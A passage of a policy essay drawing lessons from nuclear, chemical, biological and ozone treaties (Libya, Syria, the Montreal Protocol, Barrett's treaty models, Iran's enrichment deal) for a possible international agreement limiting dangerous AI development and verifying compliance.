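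People still argue about why Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes. Members of the Bush administration credited the war in Iraq. But Libyan envoys had offered to discuss their weapons in secret talks with American officials in 1999, so Libya wanted a deal before the war. The invasion and the captured ship may have made him hurry.

### What a patron can withhold

The United States could press South Korea or Taiwan by threatening to stop supplying something, and the threat was usually enough. It did not need a Security Council vote, which another power could have vetoed, and it did not have to prove a treaty violation to anyone.

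The number of countries needed to make a threat work depends on what they threaten to withhold. No other country could replace the American troops in South Korea, so the threat to withdraw them needed only the United States. Several countries sold reactors, so the threat to cut off nuclear trade worked only because France and Canada went along with it. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that together they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

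The same kind of pressure could stop some AI projects. A Gulf monarchy that buys its AI chips from American companies and relies on American forces for its defence would find it very hard to build a forbidden system against American wishes, whether or not it had signed a treaty. The United States and China have no patron, so nobody can pressure them in this way. North Korea's patron is China, which has never been willing to cut it off completely.

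A patron must also be willing to use its leverage, and stay willing. In 1975 Kissinger was slow to decide whether to oppose the French plant, and State Department officials wondered whether he feared putting too much pressure on an already nervous ally. With AI, a patron would have a further temptation not to act, because its client's data centres may be valuable as customers or partners.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

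In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, along with the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Miller found that after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way but deterred other governments from starting one.

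Both findings can be true because of a selection effect. Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build a bomb, and seventeen of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. The seventeen expect sanctions and never start. The other three, which would include North Korea, are isolated enough to go ahead, and they carry on after the United States sanctions them. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find three failures, though the threat worked seventeen times.

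The timing fits the argument, since nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds that a credible threat can also stop a programme already running, if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea in 1975 looks like a good example, since Habib and Lord thought it was counting on the Americans to back down. Scholars have generally received the argument well. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a collection of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald calls the emphasis on American sanctions "convincing".

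I would expect the true effect to be smaller than the raw decline suggests.

The states most exposed to American sanctions were often under American protection, and so had less need for a bomb. Park backed down after both threats and reassurance, and it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Nuclear exporters also tightened their rules from 1975, which made programmes harder to start.

Libya was the sort of insulated state that Miller expects to resist sanctions, yet it gave up an active weapons programme after years of them. However, the programme was going badly, and the sanctions had mostly been imposed for other reasons.

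These cases suggest that an AI agreement's penalty for building a forbidden system would have most of its effect before any state started building one, so governments would have to announce it early and make it believable. Even then, it would mainly deter states that the penalty could hurt.

### Promises to a disarmed state

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, a NATO-led coalition bombed his army, and in October rebels captured and killed him. The United States and Britain had offered him trade and normal relations in 2003 and had not promised to protect him from a rebellion, but that distinction probably mattered little to other governments with weapons programmes.

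Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick, in which the Americans had promised security to get a country to disarm and then attacked it. North Korean officials brought Libya up again in 2018, when John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed its disarmament as a model for North Korea's. The attack on Libya gives North Korea a strong reason to keep its arsenal, though it doesn't explain why North Korea built the bomb, since North Korea had already tested two devices by 2011.

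Such a leader is hard to reassure, as a simple calculation shows. Let *B* be what the leader gains from disarming if the other side keeps its promises, *L* the loss if it breaks them, and *p* the probability that it keeps them. Disarming is better than keeping the weapons only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must be greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If being overthrown is nine times as bad as sanctions relief is good, the leader has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other side will keep its promises.

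Disarming also lowers *p*, because the weapons were one of the other side's reasons for keeping its word. The government that made the promise may also lose office. A contributor to the ISSF roundtable cites President Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

South Korea and Taiwan had somewhat better grounds for trust. The United States had its own reasons to defend them, and neither was giving up a finished weapon. But in 1979 the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in favour of China and let their defence treaty lapse. At a defence symposium around then, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons despite Taiwan's promises to the Americans. Cheung reports that some people in Taiwan still regret the programme's end, and that others compare the island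 to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil and was later invaded by Russia. David Albright, who has studied the Taiwanese programme at length, thinks a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have cost Taiwan some American support.

An AI agreement could ease the problem by letting a state keep its chips in a monitored, switched-off data centre, which it could turn back on if the others broke their promises. This would reassure the disarming state but worry the others, because it would also shorten that state's breakout time.

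## The biological and chemical weapons bans, without and with inspectors

American officials detected South Korea's nuclear weapons program partly by watching the market for reprocessing plants, which few countries sell. A government that wants biological or chemical weapons can start with equipment from an ordinary vaccine factory or chemical plant, so there is less for suppliers to withhold and inspectors have far more places to check. Nearly every country has joined the treaties that ban these weapons, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

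### A ban that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 parties, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. They promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether the work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to fill a weapon, and both projects can use the same rooms and staff. Technology with both peaceful and military uses is called dual-use.

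The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections, which the Soviet Union had long resisted on its own territory. Under Article VI, a party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has filed such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry. The parties have also agreed to send one another yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that arrive.

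### The Soviet programme and the defectors

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and greatly expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Former participants have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this to the Soviet Union.

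In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but it could not send anyone to look, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to interview the victims' families and map where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

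Other governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to several sites in 1991, but Soviet hosts obstructed the visiting teams. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its military biological sites, and the arrangement gradually ended in the mid-1990s.

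Defectors could also expose a secret AI project, since it would need skilled staff who know what they are building. But Pasechnik defected some fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and a delay that long would be too late for an AI agreement.

### Why the inspection plan collapsed

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them, and inspectors could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, which ran to about 200 pages. The American delegation argued that a cheating state could easily hide from inspectors, and that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of legitimate biodefence work. In December the administration proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned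 for a year.

Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. This was reasonable, since a government that must keep a cover story consistent through repeated visits can make mistakes. The American objection was also serious. Inspections can clear a state that is cheating if a visit to a guilty laboratory looks much like a visit to an innocent one.

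The parties set up a new working group in 2022, and it was still meeting in December 2026. In a message to the group on 7 December, Secretary-General Guterres pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow the science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI is making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. In September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, a change from its position in 2001.

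The agenda is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materials. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can hold up the whole agenda.

### What the chemical inspectors do

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. They must declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain dual-use chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check. The inspectors watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which was completed in 2023, and now spend more time on industry. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024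 and marked their 500th in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Chemical companies accepted inspections more readily than drug companies accepted the biological protocol. Industry associations helped design the inspections, and the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-parties, so companies had reason to want their countries to join. It also helped that most armies no longer valued poison gas much. Governments can't be expected to feel the same about advanced AI, which many regard as the key to future wealth and military power.

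North Korea joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987 but has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It may have seen little risk in a promise that nobody would check, though one country's choices are weak evidence.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover declared sites, and a state violating the treaty would not declare the site where it was doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore gives every party the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the procedure.

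The accusing state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's director-general and 41-member Executive Council. The director-general checks that the request is complete and notifies the suspected state at least twelve hours before the inspectors land. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, vote within twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

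The inspected state must give access to the site, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can negotiate the boundary of the site and offer inspectors another way to settle their question, such as a partial view of a building. Under the convention's verification annex, the team may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before it enters the site, while inspectors watch the vehicles that leave. Including the notice period, the delay can reach about five days. The final report records how much the state cooperated, including any refusal of access.

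No party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but did not ask for an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. Each year without a request also makes a first request look more hostile.

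Governments have instead asked the OPCW for specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. These can work well when the host wants help, but challenge inspections are meant for hosts that don't, and the practical arrangements for them are incomplete. By May 2025 only 144 of the 193 parties had met their duty on long-term visas for inspectors, and 51 had not said where an inspection team may enter the country.

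### Syria

A sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which had not joined the convention. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Bashar al-Assad's government joined in September, under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid the air strikes. The Security Council then unanimously endorsed a plan to destroy the weapons, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026).

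By the middle of 2014, during Syria's civil war, foreign ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. All the removed chemicals have since been destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of 27 declared production facilities, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This was an unusual success for coercion. Air strikes could hardly have achieved it, because bombing a chemical depot may spread the poison and leaves nobody to count what remains.

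But Assad kept some weapons back. Inspectors began finding gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, seven of which had been settled by May 2026. His forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine gas was used in Douma in 2018. The United States answered both attacks with air strikes, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Chlorine is particularly hard for a treaty to control because water companies and factories need it, so Syria could lawfully keep it as long as it did not use it as a weapon.

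*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in 2018 instead of bombing, and questions one of the targets they chose. An inspection would have had a firmer legal basis than the bombing, but it probably would not have found much, because Assad's officials had been misleading inspectors for four years.

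A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council, as it later did with the panel on North Korea. No state has a veto among the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its investigators reported in 2020 that they had reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a party to the convention of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

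The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the parties had voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, but it was a light one for gassing civilians. Binding sanctions on Assad would have needed the Security Council, where Russia was protecting him.

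Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let in the inspectors, who had information on more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20, interviewed former weapons experts and collected boxes of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and called the organisation compromised, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

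In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). By then Syria had also declared another production facility. The OPCW's director-general said in a speech that in early November a team had identified more suspected equipment (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

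The work is slow even when the host government cooperates. Security threats kept the inspectors out of the country for several weeks in the spring, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one site before anyone could explain them. Syria regained its vote in July 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). It had not yet met the conditions set for Assad, but the parties had agreed to consider the new government's progress.

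Libya had followed a similar course. It joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but after Gaddafi fell in 2011 his successors found chemical munitions he had hidden. In both countries the inspectors dealt well with what the government had declared, but most of the rest was discovered only after that government fell.

### How AI research compares

A hidden weapons project is hardest to find when it fits in a small building and resembles the legitimate work around it. Biological weapons projects meet both conditions. Chemical weapons for a battlefield need larger plants and stores, but a few doses for an assassination do not. By 2017, inspectors had verified the destruction of Russia's declared chemical stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. But in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories for allegedly helping to develop the poisons used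 in a 2018 attack in England and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Inspectors are much more likely to catch a forbidden project when there are fewer places to hide it. Suppose a country has *N* sites that could hide one such project, inspectors visit *k* of them at random each year, and they recognise the project with probability *d* when they enter the right site. Their chance of catching it in a year is *dk*/*N*. With 2,000 laboratories, 40 visits and a one-in-four chance of recognition, they have a 0.5 per cent chance each year, or about 5 per cent over a decade. If the project can only run in one of 20 large data centres, and inspectors visit them all every year, the chance rises to 25 per cent each year and about 94 per cent over a decade. These numbers are invented,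 and the calculation treats each visit as an independent test, which a well-rehearsed cover story would undermine. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain under more realistic assumptions.

Training a frontier model is therefore easier to inspect than biology, because it needs a large data centre. Research on better algorithms is much more like biology, because a small team can do it on modest hardware and the results may fit in a notebook. If such research sharply reduced the computation needed for a dangerous system, inspectors would have more suspect sites to check and would lose much of their advantage.

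Data centres are also dual-use. The same chips can run a chatbot and then train a forbidden model, with little change visible to a visitor or a satellite. Chemical inspectors can test for physical residue. In Syria, they found traces of a warfare agent in samples from rotting barrels buried in the ground. An AI developer can delete its records and leave no comparable trace, or send a finished model abroad through a cable. Watching the vehicles at the gate for five days would not catch either. The building and its chips would remain, but they could have an innocent explanation.

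In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil, Peter Barnett and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. One problem they discuss is the trade-off between transparency and security, which caused the biological protocol to fail. Chemical inspectors can partly solve this problem by setting their instruments to recognise only listed chemicals, so that a company need not reveal everything in its tanks. An equivalent for AI might be a meter that records how much computation a data centre has used for training without copying the model. Secrets would be harder to protect if inspectors had to read the code or examine the model itself, because companies and armies most want to hide these.

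## The Montreal Protocol: making it costly to stay outside a treaty

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-parties much more heavily than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Every country has now signed it, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Even North Korea has been a party since 1995.

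The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up and destroy it, and they do the same damage whichever country releases them. A country that kept using CFCs would benefit from everyone else's restraint while avoiding the cost of replacing them, which economists call free riding. In 1987 the saving looked large. American goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and industry insisted no affordable substitutes existed, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

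### How the treaty attracted members

Governments were reluctant to cut CFCs unless others did too, so the treaty had a minimum-participation clause. Under *Article 16*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement mattered more because the United States used about a third of all CFCs, so the treaty could hardly have taken effect without it.

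The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the penalties for staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs that they would no longer buy from non-parties, to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and to stop subsidising sales of the equipment. A non-party is exempt from the bans on trade in chemicals and products if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds that it is keeping to the treaty's limits. A government that dislikes the treaty for political reasons can therefore avoid these bans without joining.

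Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year got ten more years to make the cuts. The treaty let rich countries produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits, partly to supply these developing countries and discourage them from building new factories in the meantime. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

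India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. It signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and the parties had offered to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts.

The treaty also solved a problem that an AI agreement would face, which is how to tighten a limit without asking every party to ratify the change. The OECD explains that a meeting of the parties can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, by majority vote if necessary, and the new schedule binds every party six months later. The 1987 text required parties only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, but later meetings brought forward a complete phase-out in rich countries to the end of 1995. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification, but a party that does not accept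 the limits on it counts as a non-party when others trade in that chemical.

### Barrett's model

The economist Scott Barrett has used the Montreal Protocol to explain when a treaty can hold together without a world government to enforce it. In such a self-enforcing treaty, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that few treaties with many members can be self-enforcing when the benefits of cooperation are large.

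Suppose there are 100 identical states. Each state that complies with the treaty loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that complies alone loses 2.5 and gains 1, so it would rather not comply. If all 100 comply, each gets 100 − 2.5 = 97.5, compared with zero if none do.

But the treaty will not keep all 100 members. Members decide together whether to comply, and with *k* members each gets *k* − 2.5 from complying, so they comply only if there are at least three of them. With exactly three, each gets 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by complying, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. A fourth state, however, gets 3 by staying out and only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining. In any group larger than three, a member saves 2.5 by leaving and loses only 1, because the others will still comply. The only stable coalition therefore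 has three members, and the 100 states together get 3 per cent of what full cooperation would give them.

Barrett argues that the 100 states could not fix this by agreeing to all stop complying if anyone leaves, because nobody would believe them. After one departure, the remaining 99 would each get 96.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping. They would renegotiate and continue, and any state thinking of leaving would know this in advance.

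A treaty can keep all 100 members if complying costs each state nearly as much as it gains when every state complies. Suppose the cost is 99.5 and the gain is 100. If one state left, the other 99 would lose by complying, so the treaty would end. But full cooperation would then leave each state only 0.5 better off. Barrett concludes that countries find it hardest to cooperate when they would gain the most from it.

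### Adding a trade penalty

Now suppose that every member refuses to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.05 from each refusal. A state that joins still loses 1.5 on balance, because it gives up 2.5 and gets 1 back from its own compliance. Once there are 30 members, it would lose just as much by staying out.

| States already in | Next state joins | Stays out, no penalty | Stays out, with penalty |
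|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.85 |
| 29 | 27.5 | 29 | 27.55 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 30 | 28.5 |
| 31 | 29.5 | 31 | 29.45 |
| 99 | 97.5 | 99 | 94.05 |

Once 30 states have joined, the next one breaks even by joining, and Barrett assumes that a state joins if it would be no worse off. Every state after that gains by joining, and the gain grows with membership. With fewer than 30 members, the penalty for staying outside is too weak, and membership falls back to three. A minimum-participation clause can get the treaty past this threshold. If the treaty takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, early members bear no costs until the penalty is strong enough to bring in the rest.

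The model leaves out differences between states in size, trade and concern about the problem. It also assumes that everyone can see who is complying, that members keep their promises, and that refusing to trade costs members nothing. If each refusal also cost the member 0.05, 65 states would have to join before the rest wanted to follow. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries with different fuel demand and different damage from pollution. They found that a threatened embargo can hold a global agreement together in some cases, but is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others.

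### How much the penalties achieved

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that the parties never had to carry out the trade bans. Other governments believed the threat because the members had a selfish reason to act on it. Without the bans, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members would have lost their factories without protecting the ozone layer. The threat also worked on a country that was already a party, according to Barrett (2000). When Russia warned that it would miss its deadlines, the others hinted that they would restrict trade with it. Barrett thinks the payments made the threat fairer, since a poor country that stayed out could no longer say that it could not afford to join.

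The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30 per cent in the next period, but it could demand an easier target for that period or refuse to take part. Barrett (2009) notes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that Canada's emissions in 2006 were 28 per cent above its target. Canada later withdrew from the protocol.

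Still, ozone was an unusually easy problem. Skin cancer made the damage expensive, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. Barrett himself argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. Some economists go further and conclude that the treaty only wrote down what its members would have done anyway. But Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have a real effect. Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules in detail, concludes that they helped significantly to attract members. The penalties probably made little difference to the United States but a lot to countries like India.

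In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033, so any effect so far came from governments and companies expecting it.

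### The illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. The treaty banned its production worldwide from 2010, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly, and in 2018 scientists announced that someone was probably making it again.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021), from the US agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, explains how scientists estimated CFC-11 emissions. Instruments at 13 remote sites measured how much of the gas was in the air. Scientists know roughly how quickly it breaks down, so they could calculate how much new gas would account for the readings. Emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in the years after 2013.

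*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had roughly doubled, from about 7,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year. The study used measurements from two stations, in South Korea and Japan, that sometimes receive polluted air from China, and traced each plume to its origin with wind data. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but emissions of the raw material for CFC-11 and of a gas that factories usually make alongside it had risen too, which pointed to new production.

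By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year and global emissions to about 52,000. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may explain the fall. *Major Climate Win* (2021), by EIA, the campaign group that had found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, credits a concerted global response. No country cut off trade with China. The producers were businesses saving money on foam, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once the evidence was public.

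The monitors did not need China's permission, because the wind carried the evidence abroad. Nothing similar would reveal a forbidden AI training run. Even with this advantage, the ozone monitors did not make a public accusation until about five years after the extra emissions began. They never identified the source of the remaining increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more but could not agree on how to run them.

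### Would this work for AI?

Members of an AI agreement could deny outsiders things most governments want, such as advanced chips, cloud computing and access to the best permitted models. Withholding chips would also slow an outsider's forbidden project, so it could help even if that government didn't change its mind. The threat would be fairly believable, since members would not want their AI companies to move to countries outside the agreement. One of the draft agreements on superintelligence includes incentives for countries that have not joined.

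An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's minimum-participation clause but count computing capacity instead of CFC consumption. A two-thirds threshold would probably keep the treaty from taking effect without the United States, which has most of the world's advanced AI chips. It might let the treaty take effect without China, so the text would have to name both countries as required parties.

The comparison is weaker on how much damage a single holdout can do. In the example, if 99 states comply and one does not, every state still gets a benefit of 99 out of a possible 100. With superintelligence, one project might cause the whole disaster, and the benefit could then fall to almost nothing. This is a weakest-link problem, and slides by Barrett for the National Academies treat polio eradication as another. After parts of northern Nigeria suspended vaccination in 2003, the virus spread back to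 many countries that had eliminated it. The ozone layer, by contrast, could begin to recover before every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, which took until 2009.

Trade penalties also have little effect on a state that hardly trades. If a state in the example traded with only five others, it would lose 0.25 and save 1.5 by staying out, even if all 99 other states had joined. North Korea is close to this position after the sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

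A government may also expect a large private gain from building the forbidden system, such as military superiority over its neighbours. In the example, an ordinary trading state saves 1.5 by staying out of the treaty but loses 4.95 if all 99 other states boycott it, so any extra gain above 3.45 would make staying out worthwhile. Members could raise the penalty, but Barrett warns that more severe threats are usually less believable, and a complete boycott of the United States or China would be extremely expensive for everyone else.

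Payments might influence some states that penalties cannot. North Korea has taken money from the ozone fund, but giving up CFCs did not threaten its government's survival. The government would probably ask for far more to give up an AI system that it valued as highly as its nuclear weapons, and paying it would give other governments a reason to start their own projects.

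## Iran's nuclear programme, and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Penalties and payments have little effect on a government that expects the forbidden weapon to keep it safe. Iran's leaders appear to have wanted at least the ability to build a nuclear bomb. Over twenty years, other governments tried to stop them with sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated deal, air strikes and finally war. Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and, unlike North Korea, has not withdrawn. Its case is also relevant to a proposal to control AI without a treaty, in which rival states would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

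### Sanctions and Stuxnet

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations, though the IAEA later concluded that it had also done coordinated work on a bomb until 2003. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, and by 2010 it had imposed four rounds of sanctions. China and Russia voted for all four, but the sanctions mainly covered nuclear and missile goods, arms, and listed people and companies, and did not restrict the oil trade. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

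Iran kept expanding its enrichment programme, from about 3,000 installed centrifuges at the end of 2007 to about 19,000 six years later. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, probably slowed the expansion a little. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. It made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attack probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Iran soon replaced the broken machines. But Stuxnet killed nobody and did not start a war, which explains much of the appeal of sabotage.

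In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim deal that froze parts of its programme. Lost oil income helps explain why, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The main aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which American officials defined as the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

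Breakout time depends on a country's enrichment capacity, the size of its uranium stockpile and how enriched that stockpile already is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, but a bomb needs the rarer uranium-235. Centrifuges separate the two, removing most of the unwanted uranium-238 in the early stages.

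| Share of uranium-235 | Where it is found | Unwanted atoms left for each atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | About 140 |
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under the deal | 26 |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 4 |
| 60% | Iran's highest level from 2021 | 0.7 |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 0.1 |

Iran could therefore get most of the way to a bomb while producing nothing that would work in one. For ten years, the deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with about 5,000 centrifuges. For fifteen years, it capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock of enriched uranium, in the gas form that centrifuges use, at 300 kilograms. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor the manufacture of centrifuges, which made it harder to equip a secret plant. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

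An AI agreement could similarly lengthen breakout time by limiting the chips a country has and the capability of the models it may keep. A project that starts from a very capable model has less work left to do.

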